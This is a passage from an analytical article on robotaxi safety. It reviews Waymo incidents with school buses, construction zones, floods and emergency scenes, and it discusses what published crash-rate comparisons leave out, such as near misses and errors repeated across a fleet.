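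In the fifth crash, the most interesting for this topic, a car began a right turn and stopped for pedestrians on the crosswalk, and a scooter rider coming up the bike lane hit its side. Either a forecast that underestimated the rider's speed or the rider's own inattention could have caused this crash.

Operators write these reports themselves, which calls for some caution. Jang used a language model to extract the facts from the narratives and compared its output with the coded contact points. In 26 crashes, the contact points indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other party. The model's output matched in only seven of these, because it tended to follow the operator's account.

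### Known things in unusual situations

**School buses.** American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car passing such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation a month later, according to The Robot Report. The Austin school district listed 19 such cases since the start of the school year. *Waymo responds to safety concerns amid investigation into incidents* (McCarthy, 2025) reports that a Texas school district asked Waymo to take its cars off the road during pick-up and drop-off. Waymo announced a software recall in December.

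The update apparently did not fix the problem. Waymo says it had reached its cars by November 2025, but Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, reports that NHTSA is reviewing the recall of more than 2,800 vehicles because most of the incidents appear to have happened after the update. In March 2026, Wired reported that a school district had also tried, without success, to help train the cars to stop for buses.

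Koopman, who cites the Wired report, speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a single trained system turns sensor data into driving. Such a system can learn sophisticated behaviour with less engineering, but it may be hard to work out which training data would correct an unwanted behaviour. The earlier estimates of how much safer a vehicle becomes with each fix assumed that every fix works, and the school bus case gives reason to doubt that.

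Koopman also explains why combinations of ordinary objects can be difficult for an automated vehicle. A person with a hand on a fixed stop sign is probably waiting to cross, and the car can drive on once the person has gone. A road worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole wants the car to wait until the worker turns the sign. Any good training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but the right response depends on how they relate to each other in the scene.

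In early April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a "ramp closed" sign into a freeway construction zone. Cars entered construction zones five more times on 19 April, and Hawkins counts at least 13 entries in five weeks. Waymo limited its freeway driving, but in May its cars drove into a freeway lane with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company then suspended freeway service there and in three other places. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports the recall that followed in June.

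In late April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into a flooded road. According to the company, the car detected the water and identified it as possibly too deep, but only slowed down. The fault lay in the response, so better detection would not have helped. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and withdrew from many of the roads with the highest flood risk. Avoiding those roads protects passengers, but it doesn't make the cars any better at judging water elsewhere. Hawkins described the permanent fix as still in progress in November.

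**Emergency scenes.** Police officers at an emergency often overrule the traffic lights with hand signals. The Austin Chronicle quotes a police lieutenant as saying that automated vehicles comply more with the lights than with the officers. In October 2025, a Waymo car in Austin entered a fire scene, backed over a hose and got stuck. The city expects companies to keep their cars about 1,000 feet (300 metres) from major emergencies. On 1 March 2026, during the response to a mass shooting, this exclusion zone was set up late and was much too small.

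Other cities had similar trouble. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Malfunctions Cause Traffic Disruptions and Emergency Response Interventions* (2026) mentions stuck cars in California and blocked intersections in Nashville. A Wired report from April, *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, describes a two-hour meeting that Waymo declined to attend. A Waymo spokesperson said the substantive conversations had already taken place and the company would keep working with Austin's first responders. In July, NHTSA demanded urgent fixes from self-driving companies, according to OECD's *US Regulators Warn Self-Driving Car Companies Over Interference with Emergency Responders* (2026).

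A single dark traffic light causes little trouble, but in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, so many failed at once that Waymo's remote staff couldn't handle them all. The company has since added an alert, but testing it will take another large power cut.

Two crashes did the most to shut down whole programmes. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that its software had switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and had discarded the record of her earlier movement with each change. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

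### How many involve a new kind of road user?

| Incident | Cause | Did the repair hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | New kind of road user | Unclear |
| School buses | Known thing, unusual context | Apparently not |
| Closed freeways | Known thing, unusual context | First limits did not; recall unclear |
| Floods | Known thing, unusual context | Permanent fix pending in November |
| Emergency scenes | Known thing, unusual context | Not on 1 March |
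| Power cut | Known thing, unusual context | Not yet tested |
| Uber and Cruise crashes | Known thing, unusual context | Programmes closed |
| Six scooter collisions | No sign that novelty mattered | Does not apply |
| Child in Santa Monica | Unrelated to novelty | Does not apply |

The last row refers to a collision on 23 January 2026, when an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old crossing the street in a school zone, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child had minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. A child near a school is easy to foresee, so the open question is whether 17 mph was slow enough.

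Only one incident, the one with the delivery robot, clearly involves a new kind of road user. The cone protests of 2023 would be a second if a pedestrian who deliberately immobilises a car counts as a new kind. Most of the problems came from buses, signs, water and police officers, all of which predate robotaxis.

The count may be low because the cars handle newcomers well or because newcomers are still rare on their streets. Some cases may also be hidden, because crash reports don't include the class the software had assigned to a rider. The list is skewed towards incidents alarming enough to reach the news. It can't show how dangerous an encounter with a delivery robot is, since nobody has published how many encounters ended well.

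### What crash rates leave out

Waymo's rate of injury crashes in Austin is 84 per cent below its human benchmark. That rate doesn't count the 19 cases the school district listed in which a Waymo car drove past a stopped school bus and hit nobody. Waymo also excludes cases where a scooter rider swerves to avoid a robotaxi and falls without touching it, because police databases don't count vehicles that had no contact. Such cases are therefore missing from both Waymo's rate and the benchmark.

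Near misses are even harder to count. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found hundreds of incidents in government records, police reports, lawsuits and videos. San Francisco residents complained of close calls with pedestrians, cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. Police said they were often called out to stalled cars and that some suspects had used robotaxis to get away after alleged thefts.

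Waymo told CNN that these incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides and that it had more than halved its emergency calls about passengers. Both sides may be right, because complaints can't establish a rate without a count of all encounters, and neither can a count of uneventful rides. An Arizona bill that would have required companies to report near misses failed to advance.

Errors also repeat across a fleet in a way that human errors don't. Five cars entered closed construction zones on one day because they all ran the same software. The usual confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent. If Waymo's injury crashes came in groups of five with a common cause, the interval for the 82 per cent reduction would widen from 79–85 to about 76–88 per cent, so the main result would still hold. But the calculation covers only errors that have already caused crashes, and Waymo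 pools the data from all its software versions. A faulty new release would be hard to spot in the pooled data, because a week of driving adds only about 1.5 per cent to the total distance.

The comparison also covers only cities that Waymo chose, none of which has appreciable snowfall, and it excludes freeways. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo doesn't yet operate, or to other companies, most of which publish little or no mileage data. Remote assistants also help the cars, so the record doesn't show how the software would perform alone.

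Above all, the rate describes the traffic that the cars have met so far. Suppose they meet a new kind of machine once every 100,000 miles and injure its rider in one of every 1,000 encounters. Over 271.3 million miles, they would have about 2,700 encounters and cause about three injuries, which nobody would notice among 182. If the machine became a hundred times more common, the cars would cause about 270 such injuries over the same distance, and the total would more than double with no change in the software.
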